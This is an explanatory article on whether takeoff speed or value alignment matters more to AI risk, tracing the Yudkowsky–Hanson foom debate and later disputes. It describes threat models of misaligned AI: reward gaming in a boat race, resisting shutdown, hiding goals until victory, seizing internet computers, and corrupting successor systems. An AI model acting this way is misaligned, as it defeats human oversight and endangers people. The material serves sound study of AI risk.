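# Takeoff speed and value alignment: which matters more in the debate about AI risk

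## What do "takeoff speed" and "value alignment" mean?

Takeoff speed and value alignment are two issues in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Value alignment, usually just called "alignment", is how well an AI's goals match human values. Some people think the danger comes mostly from speed, because an AI that surpassed its makers in a week would leave them no time to fix anything. Others think it comes mostly from alignment, because an AI with bad goals is dangerous at any pace. A third group rejects the choice between the two. The dispute goes back to a 2008 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson, and it became heated again in 2025 over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Participants have often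 argued about different things because both terms have several meanings.

### Where takeoff starts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Takeoff is the transition from AGI towards superintelligence.

The starting point of takeoff, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware of earlier work by a researcher named Gubrud. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues list eight definitions, ranging from AI that can do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the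 Industrial Revolution did. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 57 per cent.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who helped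 found the field, thinks that a system that must read the whole internet to learn does not yet qualify. Takeoff is measured from the arrival of AGI, so if Bach is right, it has not begun. If Agüera y Arcas is right, it has been under way for at least three years, which already rules out the most abrupt versions of it.

Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which is a separate question from takeoff speed. Someone could expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year and superintelligence thirty years after that. People have less time to prepare for takeoff if AGI arrives soon, and less time to react once takeoff begins if it is fast. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some leaders of AI companies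 expected AGI within one to four years.

### Five things people call "fast takeoff"

Even people who agree on where takeoff starts may measure it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used clock time, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic measure, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained, so a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could easily be moderate by Bostrom's. Sarma and colleagues note that the two measures can also give different results if AI improves quickly inside laboratories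 before anyone puts it to use.

The most useful sorting comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separated five properties that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Fast takeoff: the most advanced AI goes from one level of ability to a much higher and riskier one in a short time.
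2. Discontinuous takeoff: the rise is much faster than an extrapolation of past progress would have predicted.
3. Concentrated takeoff, which others call local: one actor, possibly an AI itself, ends up with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
4. Intelligence explosion: feedback loops driven by AI make its abilities grow explosively, at least for a while.
5. Recursive self-improvement: a particular AI system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

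A takeoff can have one of these properties and lack the rest. Suppose that some measure of ability has to rise a thousandfold. If developers release a new system every month, each twice as able as the last, they get there in ten months. This is fast but gradual, because each system is only twice as able as one they already know. Now suppose instead that ability barely changes for fifteen years, until a new method multiplies it by thirty-two, and that the same happens over the next fifteen years. The rise takes thirty years, which is slow by Bostrom's definition, but developers twice face a system thirty-two times as able as any they have tested.

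Some technologies have advanced gradually and others in jumps. The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives firearms as an example of gradual progress. The arquebus led to the musket and the musket to the rifle, and the pace rose sharply during the industrial revolution without any single leap. Powered flight came as a jump, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also came as a jump, because a fission chain reaction does not happen until every piece is in place. The essay's argument for expecting gradual progress in AI depends on gradual progress being the norm, and it would fail if general intelligence had a threshold like that of fission.

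Carlsmith's test for a discontinuity depends on which stretch of the past one extrapolates. According to the same essay, world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, although the industrial revolution looks like a sudden explosion on a scale of millennia. The monthly doublings above would count as discontinuous on his test if earlier systems had doubled only once a year. The size of the step between one system and the next is a better guide than this test to whether developers can learn from the first before they build the second.

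The intelligence explosion is the oldest of these ideas. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good but uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly than Carlsmith does, to cover any use of AI in building better AI, even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. The difference matters when reading company announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", which is recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense. It would count in Carlsmith's sense only if the model went on to improve itself repeatedly, and even then the loop might peter out. Researchers use growth models to try to work out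 when it would keep going.

### Aligned with whom?

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined alignment narrowly. An AI has "intent alignment" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it lacks the skill to succeed. Carlsmith imagines an AI that loses money trading shares because it misjudged a price. It was trying to make money, as its designer intended, so the fault lies in its competence rather than its goals. He says misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

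Misalignment need not involve anything like malice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects cases in which a system followed its instructions literally but missed their purpose. In one, developers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The AI drove in small circles, picking up bonuses and ramming other boats. It outscored every human player but failed at the race.

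Sharing human values is a larger demand than following an operator's intentions. Bostrom, in a 2015 talk that Carlsmith quotes, hoped for a superintelligence "fundamentally on our side because it shares our values". Carlsmith thinks many systems need less than this. A cleaning robot can do its job without knowing its owner's views on politics or romance, and it can shut down or ask for guidance when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee. But a system that follows its operator can still be bad for everyone else. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, building Fred, who has the same aim and is therefore fully aligned with him. An engineer who reports that a system is aligned may mean only that it follows its operator, whether or not the operator's aims are good.

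The usual explanation for how a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an AI could apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach as well as to curing disease. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. He allows small exceptions: a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis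 concerns only what is possible, not how likely a real training process is to produce bad goals, but it removes one reason for confidence that intelligence will produce good ones.

Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps help an AI achieve a very wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. An AI that places no value on its own survival still has a reason to avoid being switched off if it could count more sand while running. Carlsmith points to an early experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The AIs were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. The experiment shows that control of resources is useful, but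 not that training cannot suppress the habit, because the trainers were not trying to discourage it. Misalignment also does not always lead to power-seeking. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI in charge of an electrical grid has a flaw in its goals that makes it cut off one of two towns during certain storms. People suffer, but the AI does not try to gain control of anything.

### The argument for catastrophe

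With these terms in place, the core argument has four premises:

1. People build AI that can plan and act at or above the level of the best humans in fields that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Its goals are wrong.
3. It can gain enough power to override people.
4. People cannot correct it in time.

If all four hold, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith's version has six premises, including that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. He put the chance that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

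Alignment bears on premise 2. Instrumental convergence connects premise 2 to premise 3 because it gives an AI with wrong goals a reason to seek power. Whether the AI succeeds depends on its abilities and on the opposition it meets.

Takeoff bears mainly on premises 3 and 4. A concentrated takeoff makes premise 3 more likely, because the leading system would face no rival of similar strength. A takeoff that takes little calendar time makes premise 4 more likely. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* attributes to Bostrom the view that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem. Large jumps also support premise 4. Ord argues that they would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate power. An intelligence explosion or a self-improving system matters to the argument largely because of the speed,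 jumps or concentration it causes.

However, how much time is enough depends on how fast people learn to control AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), between the capability of AI and people's capability to control it. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control, even if progress is smooth. A widening gap may still be small, and control can be inadequate without any acceleration. Premise 4 therefore depends as much on the speed of progress in control as on the speed of progress in AI. Carlsmith likewise holds that serious risk can arise without any of his five properties. Many misaligned systems of similar ability, none of them dominant, could together leave humans powerless, much as chimpanzees are powerless although no single human rules the world.

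Takeoff also affects premise 2. Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, which would make wrong goals more likely. He adds that a single misaligned AI that helped build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

Combining the two questions gives four cases:

| | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI goes from AGI to superintelligence within days or weeks and acts on human values throughout. Institutions have almost no time to adapt. | AI goes from AGI to superintelligence within days or weeks with goals that people would reject. They must find the fault beforehand or in those few weeks. |
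| Slow takeoff | AI grows more capable over decades and keeps to human values. Laws, jobs and institutions can change along with it. | AI grows more capable over decades while pursuing wrong goals, perhaps in many systems at once. People have time to correct it, if they can see the fault and choose to act. |

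## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about?

The idea of an intelligence explosion came with a worry about control from the start. I. J. Good's 1965 paragraph on machines that design better machines ended with the prediction that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his sentence in full, but Gizmodo points out that writers often leave out the condition.

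The condition is odd because it requires obedience, which is less than good values, and because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which doesn't help if it deceives them. Good had come closer to what people now call alignment in a lecture six years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He forecast an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in human extinction, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) finds the fear of a rapid machine takeover in Alan Turing's work of 1951, and credits Good's lecture with both the mechanism and the need for human-friendly goals. Still, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

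Good's two passages leave open how long the explosion would take and whether a single machine would lead it. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about both questions in more than fifty posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a second debate on the subject, which they held in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. "Foom" was their slang for the takeoff Yudkowsky expected, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

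### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

Yudkowsky noted that human researchers have improved computers enormously while their own brains have stayed the same. He compared this to owning a bond and spending the interest, which brings in the same sum every year. An AI that rewrites its own code would be like an investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds. Technology already improves at a roughly exponential rate without such reinvestment, so he expected steeper growth with it.

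He gave a simple model. Let *y* be the total amount of research so far, and suppose that the speed of computer chips grows as e<sup>*y*</sup>. Human researchers work at a constant pace, so chips improve exponentially. If the researchers are programs running on the newest chips, they speed up as the chips do:

d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*y*</sup>, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

Here *t* is calendar time and *C* is a constant, and research becomes infinitely fast when *t* reaches *C*. With chips that double in speed every eighteen months and researchers who start at human speed, this happens after about two years and two months. After two years the researchers already work thirteen times as fast as at the start. Yudkowsky did not take the infinity literally, but he thought the formula would hold for as long as human researchers could have kept up exponential growth.

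Hanson found this argument unpersuasive because it leaves too much out. In a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, yet the economy as a whole nearly always grows exponentially. He counted at most three times in human history when the growth rate changed substantially. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other and ignores diminishing returns can get an equation that goes to infinity. For growth to really explode, the feedback between the factors would have to be much stronger than everything that slows it down.

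Yudkowsky thought that, besides the self-improvement loop, any of three things could turn an AI's slow improvement into an explosion. The AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more, and every later improvement would then run on thousands of times as much hardware. Small changes in its design might also produce a large jump in ability. He saw weak evidence for this in the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Finally, an AI that came to understand the theory of AI could redesign itself completely.

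Yudkowsky's argument for a takeoff of less than a week was weaker. A 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations one after another in a week and nearly 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the number of operations needed for an intelligence explosion should fall inside that range, so he expected it to take less than a week or more than a century. He called his version of the argument "pretty naive". Hanson answered with a parody in which a company surveys every possible model of demand for its product, finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or explosive growth, and asks for a million dollars, citing the explosive ones. Investors should refuse, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Hanson's argument is stronger, because not knowing how many steps a process needs does not make every power of ten equally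 likely, and how other things have grown is evidence.

Rapid improvement would leave one AI ahead only if the others did not speed up too. Yudkowsky thought they would not, because AIs of different designs would be unable to share what they learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms a concept of it in its own internal code. Even two copies of one program would need a special language to exchange such concepts. AI researchers in 2008 shared data, but they did not buy ready-made knowledge from one another to plug into their systems. Yudkowsky therefore expected each AI's improvements to build on one another without spreading to other AIs.

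### Hanson's case for many winners

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to privately use its tools to improve its tools until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over any industry. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, since better computers made the team only a little better at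 improving computers.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if information leaks, if firms share standards, or if they buy parts from each other. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added the factor he cared about most, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself.

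By December Hanson had narrowed the issue to what minds are made of. He called a mind's basic design its architecture and the many smaller things inside it its content. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers keep to common standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. To leave the others behind, a project would need a long run of deep insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson said was "nowhere near enough". He guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty powers of ten to go from unimportant to able to take over the world.

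Yudkowsky's figure was far lower than Hanson's. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold rise before it could build advanced nanotechnology. The millionfold gain from twenty insights, which Hanson thought fell hopelessly short, would therefore have been enough for Yudkowsky. Hanson was measuring an AI's total capacity to do things, much as one measures economic output, so he thought an AI would have to match the world's capacity to overpower it. Yudkowsky expected a shortcut, in which the AI orders custom proteins by post and uses them to build tiny factories. Hanson doubted that a week-old machine could outbuild the rest of the world from a few mail-order proteins. Much of their disagreement about whether such growth was believable was about how much growth an AI would need.

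Later developments in AI support each of them on different points. Language models get most of their ability from an enormous body of human writing, and rival companies train similar designs on similar text. This is much closer to Hanson's industry of shared content than to isolated AIs with private concepts. But Hanson had also called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design "pure fantasy", and developers have made a lot of progress by doing something like that. Yudkowsky was right that an AI able to do one intellectually demanding job would probably be able to learn many others, but he dismissed neural networks, the technology behind every language model.

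### The dispute over values

Hanson and Yudkowsky at first used the word "friendly" differently. In a November post, Hanson used it for the risk that one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that his own use of the word referred to an AI's goals and behaviour, so an AI more powerful than everyone else could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence. Nearly three weeks later, he gave the two issues separate names. "Project friendliness" concerns how the winners of a race to build AI treat the losers, and "product friendliness" concerns whether the AI cooperates with its makers or rebels. Yudkowsky said without hesitation that product friendliness was his main concern.

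Yudkowsky's reason was what he expected to happen to an AI's goals as it improved itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions, he described developers with a shallow understanding of intelligence building an AI that can modify itself. Its early changes make it more capable, but they may also alter its values by accident, because it is not yet skilled enough to prevent this. Eventually it learns to improve itself without changing its values, and it keeps whatever values it has at that point forever. Bostrom's sand-counting AI would have a reason to preserve its goal, since a later version that wanted something else would count less sand.

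Yudkowsky therefore wanted a guarantee that an AI could make a billion changes to itself in a row without altering its goals. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they would survive a billion independent changes would be about 37 per cent. He thought the guarantee would have to come from new mathematics rather than testing, because developers test an AI while it is weak, in circumstances unlike those it will face once it is strong.

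Hanson asked why developers couldn't learn about an AI's later values by watching it closely as it passed through near-human levels, slowing down where necessary. He thought the danger came mainly from overconfidence, and that if every project took the problem seriously, they would all isolate their AIs, test them and hold back. He argued that AI developers, like people who raise pit bulls, should have to show that they could pay for any damage, perhaps through insurance. Insurers would then require tests. Yudkowsky's objection to testing has little to do with speed, because it would apply however long the tests lasted. But Hanson's remedy would fail if an AI went from obscure to dominant in a week, because nobody could slow it down in time.

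Even a perfect guarantee that an AI would have good values would not have satisfied Hanson. He argued that most people who believed someone could build an AI to take over the world would see the attempt as an act of war, however kind the AI's values were supposed to be. In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), he had warned that people can treat any new technology as a fight to the finish, and that this kind of war is self-fulfilling because each side has to fight once it believes the other will. He wanted the makers of new minds to seek ordinary profits and depend on one another.

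Yudkowsky protested in *What I Think, If Not Why* that he did not intend to give the AI his personal values. He wanted it to work out what the whole human species would want after full reflection, and to act on whatever had the most coherent support. Hanson replied in the comments that this was still Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would not be grateful for it. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into three shares. He conceded that such a person has a preference for fairness, but denied that this puts them on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. The comparison addresses a charge of selfishness, but not Hanson's complaint that nobody had agreed to let Yudkowsky do the dividing.

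They came closer to agreeing when Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone handed him unlimited power. Hanson said he would take advice and think very carefully before acting. He admitted that he would take such power himself if somebody else was about to and he thought he would use it better. He also approved of people working on plans like Yudkowsky's. He still objected that people might overestimate the chance of this scenario and neglect more important ones, an argument he developed in a 2017 essay. Their dispute about taking over the world was thus largely about whether any one project could do it.

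### A takeoff of two years

Hanson usually described Yudkowsky's scenario as lasting about a week. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky said that the explosion would probably be fast, but that his core argument would work just as well if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local explosion, and that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

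Two years is long enough for governments to act, but only if they know about the AI. One reader argued in the comments that the secret would not last, because any insider who disliked the AI's planned values could threaten to go public. Another pointed out that an AI doing anything visible would probably be doing something that at least some people wanted, and those people might not want to destroy it. Hanson's year of warning depends on someone noticing the AI and on enough people agreeing that it is dangerous. A longer takeoff makes both more likely but does not guarantee either.

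### Separating growth from goals

Yudkowsky later wrote up his side of the growth question as a technical report. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement an AI would get from reinvesting the improvements it had already made. He quoted Good's paragraph but left out the condition about docility. As an illustration he used a nuclear pile, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, and described three possibilities for AI:

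| Returns on reinvestment | What happens |
|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Each improvement yields a smaller one, and self-improvement fizzles out. |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy, and no single AI contributes much of it. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. |
| *k* well above 1 | The first AI to get lasting returns from improving itself explodes. This is Yudkowsky's view. |

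The first artificial pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006. Because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, its output doubled only every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi's team time to shut it down. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew about this difference in advance because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands intelligence that well.

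Yudkowsky deliberately set aside an AI's preferences and asked how fast it could improve if it tried as hard as it could, since there is no point in designing an AI to hold back if its top speed is already slow. He also wanted to avoid a circular argument in which people dismiss an intelligence explosion because regulators would prevent it, then dismiss the possibility that regulators would fail because an explosion is impossible. He thought that whether it was good or bad for an AI to gain great power depended strictly on the AI's goals.

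Yudkowsky brought takeoff speed and value alignment back together in a short summary of four theses. The intelligence explosion thesis implies that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could determine most of what happens afterwards. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence, described in the previous section, are reasons to think that those preferences could be almost anything and still lead the AI to seize resources that people need. The fourth thesis, complexity of value, holds that human values are too intricate to compress into an instruction such as "make people happy". On this account, a high *k* makes it more important to get the AI's goals right but is not evidence about whether anyone will.

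In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connected speed and values more closely through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Speed matters because it affects how far ahead one project can get. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before its rival begins. If it lasts ten years, both projects are in takeoff for nearly the whole time, and neither may ever get far enough ahead. Bostrom thought a takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. Values matter because an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could shape the future to suit its own goals, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it.

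### Speed, locality and values

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than it seemed. Hanson expected emulations of human brains, which he called "ems", to arrive before other human-level AI. He guessed that the world economy, which now takes more than a decade to double, would then double every week to every month. But he could not believe that a single project would grow at the rate Yudkowsky described while everyone else stood still.

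Hanson wrote near the end of the debate that locality was "the real sticking point". The economist James Miller suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) that the two might not contradict each other even on this. In his reading, Hanson claimed that no group would dominate once ems existed, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about the eve of the singularity and what came after it. Both could be right if a long time separated the two periods.

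Yudkowsky and Hanson would still have disagreed about AIs' goals and institutions if they had settled every question about takeoff, including whether it would be local. Yudkowsky told Hanson that even if no AI pulled ahead of the other AIs, all of them together could pull ahead of people. He argued that AIs that cared nothing for human life would find it easy and profitable to cut slow, unproductive humans out of the legal system. Hanson expected values to keep changing from one generation to the next in any case. He replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could hardly exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that AIs able to read each other's source code would have no such trouble coordinating.

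A person can also side with Yudkowsky on goals and with Hanson on takeoff. A reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib (2016) accepted that an AI with bad goals would hide them until it was almost certain of victory, but judged that Hanson had won the debate about foom.

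## Why are the two questions so often run together?

Someone who decides that Hanson won the foom debate learns very little about what an AI's goals would be. Yet some people treat doubts about a fast takeoff as doubts about the whole danger. In Carlsmith's experience, some people assume the risk requires some mix of his five takeoff properties, which he disagrees with. He suspected that they got this idea from the emphasis of earlier writers. At least five confusions encourage this assumption.

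### One scenario with both problems in it

The best-known early scenario contained both a fast takeoff and wrong values. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once held the title of research director at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, gave it a lasting name, the "Scary Idea", in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). He described it as the idea that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from what people at the institute had said.

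Two years later he discussed the idea with the institute's director in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. A reader offered a shorter version of the argument in the comments:

1. A "hard" takeoff, meaning a sudden and very fast one, gives an AI godlike power.
2. During the takeoff the AI's goals become fixed forever.
3. Unless those goals include every value that matters to people, the results are horrible.
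4. An AI has almost no chance of arriving at human values by itself, so somebody has to program them in precisely.

The reader thought that only step 1 was speculative, and that anyone who already believed in a hard takeoff should find the rest irrefutable. This makes the whole case seem to depend on takeoff, although steps 3 and 4 have nothing to do with speed. If takeoff lasts thirty years, step 1 is false and the argument as written fails, yet an AI could still end up with goals that leave out something people care about. Another reader replied that step 2 was also questionable and that nobody had given impressive technical arguments for steps 3 and 4.

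Goertzel was more careful than many of those who later agreed with him, because he judged each claim separately. He found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would not be friendly to people. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about how a hard takeoff would turn out if it began with an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven to be.

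In the dialogue, Goertzel mostly agreed with a paper from the institute that claimed human-level AI had a good chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. He was therefore not a takeoff sceptic. He rejected the near-certainty of disaster, and much of his reason for doing so concerned goals.

Within days of Goertzel's essay, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010) asked the institute to state its probabilities and explain its reasoning. With a separate probability for each step in the argument, readers could have seen which steps a critic rejected.

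### Several meanings of "takeoff"

Sammy Martin wrote *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. His main point is that the old argument about machines designing better machines shows only that growth would be very fast once AI surpassed people at everything. It does not show how growth would speed up from its present rate to that point.

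To illustrate this, Martin added a curve to a diagram from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's original, AI improves at a fairly steady rate until it reaches human level, when it can start improving itself and the rate suddenly rises. On Martin's curve, AI that is slightly useful for research speeds research up slightly, and better AI speeds it up more. The two curves end about equally steep, but if the research is equally difficult, Martin's gradual curve reaches that steepness sooner because the AI starts helping sooner.

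A "slow" takeoff in this sense can therefore finish sooner than a "fast" one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), a writer who goes by Raemon admitted to having long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time. Christiano had popularised the term to mean a smooth takeoff. Raemon worried that policymakers would make the same mistake and think they had longer to prepare. One commenter had understood slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, thinking people would have time to fix things as AI gradually became more powerful.

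Locality, or whether a single AI or project pulls ahead of the rest, is a further question. Martin thinks a large discontinuity would almost guarantee that one AI ends up dominant, but he quotes a scenario in which a single project wins even though no system needs to be a great leap beyond the one before it. In that scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries while still using everyone else's. The front-runner begins a year ahead, and spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. By then research is moving so quickly that six months equals 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution.

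The same meanings got mixed up again in 2025, when Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*. She wrote that everything else in the book depended on an intelligence explosion, or foom, which she described as ending with a single AI that exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that several AIs could take off at about the same time, so an intelligence explosion need not have a single winner. He also objected that Collier seemed to equate continuous progress with slow progress. The scenario *AI 2027* had extrapolated existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

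Collier accepted part of this in the comments. She said she had written drafts that tried to distinguish foom, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but in the published version she dropped the distinctions and "went with the most extreme formulation", which she now agreed was inaccurate. She kept the narrower claim that the book's argument depends on a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems, because otherwise developers could learn from the earlier ones. This claim is about the size of one step, so she could hold it whether takeoff lasts a month or ten years.

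### What makes an AI dangerous

People call an AI dangerous because of its goals or because of its abilities. Alignment is about its goals, while takeoff mostly affects its abilities and how soon it gains them. Two people can therefore agree that AI is dangerous but have different reasons.

Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread, whereas an AI that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it. He also imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimpanzees do not care about helping people, and would seize power if it brought them more food. They can do little harm in the laboratory, but people outside begin to depend on them because anyone who refuses to use them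 falls behind competitors who do. This makes the chimpanzees much more dangerous, although their intelligence and motives have not changed. A misaligned AI could also become more powerful without any takeoff if people came to depend on it.

A single definition can easily combine motive and power. Harms wrote that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world". Collier answered that such a thing can take over the world by definition, but that a superintelligence with bad goals might still be unable to. Its plans might depend on biological experiments that take a long time however intelligent the planner is. She also thought that no level of intelligence guarantees success, because much depends on how people and other AIs respond. Building "it" would be disastrous under Harms's definition, but he still needs a separate argument that developers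 who get the goals wrong will have built something that powerful.

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks too many people look only at an AI's motives. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. He thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue. If he is right, a perfectly obedient AI could still lead to catastrophe in the hands of someone like Carlsmith's Bob, who wants only paperclips.

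### When to worry and whether to worry

A fast takeoff would be a reason to prepare early, since nobody could prepare once it had begun. People sometimes mistakenly treat it as the reason to believe there is a danger at all, and then they take any evidence for a slow takeoff as evidence of safety.

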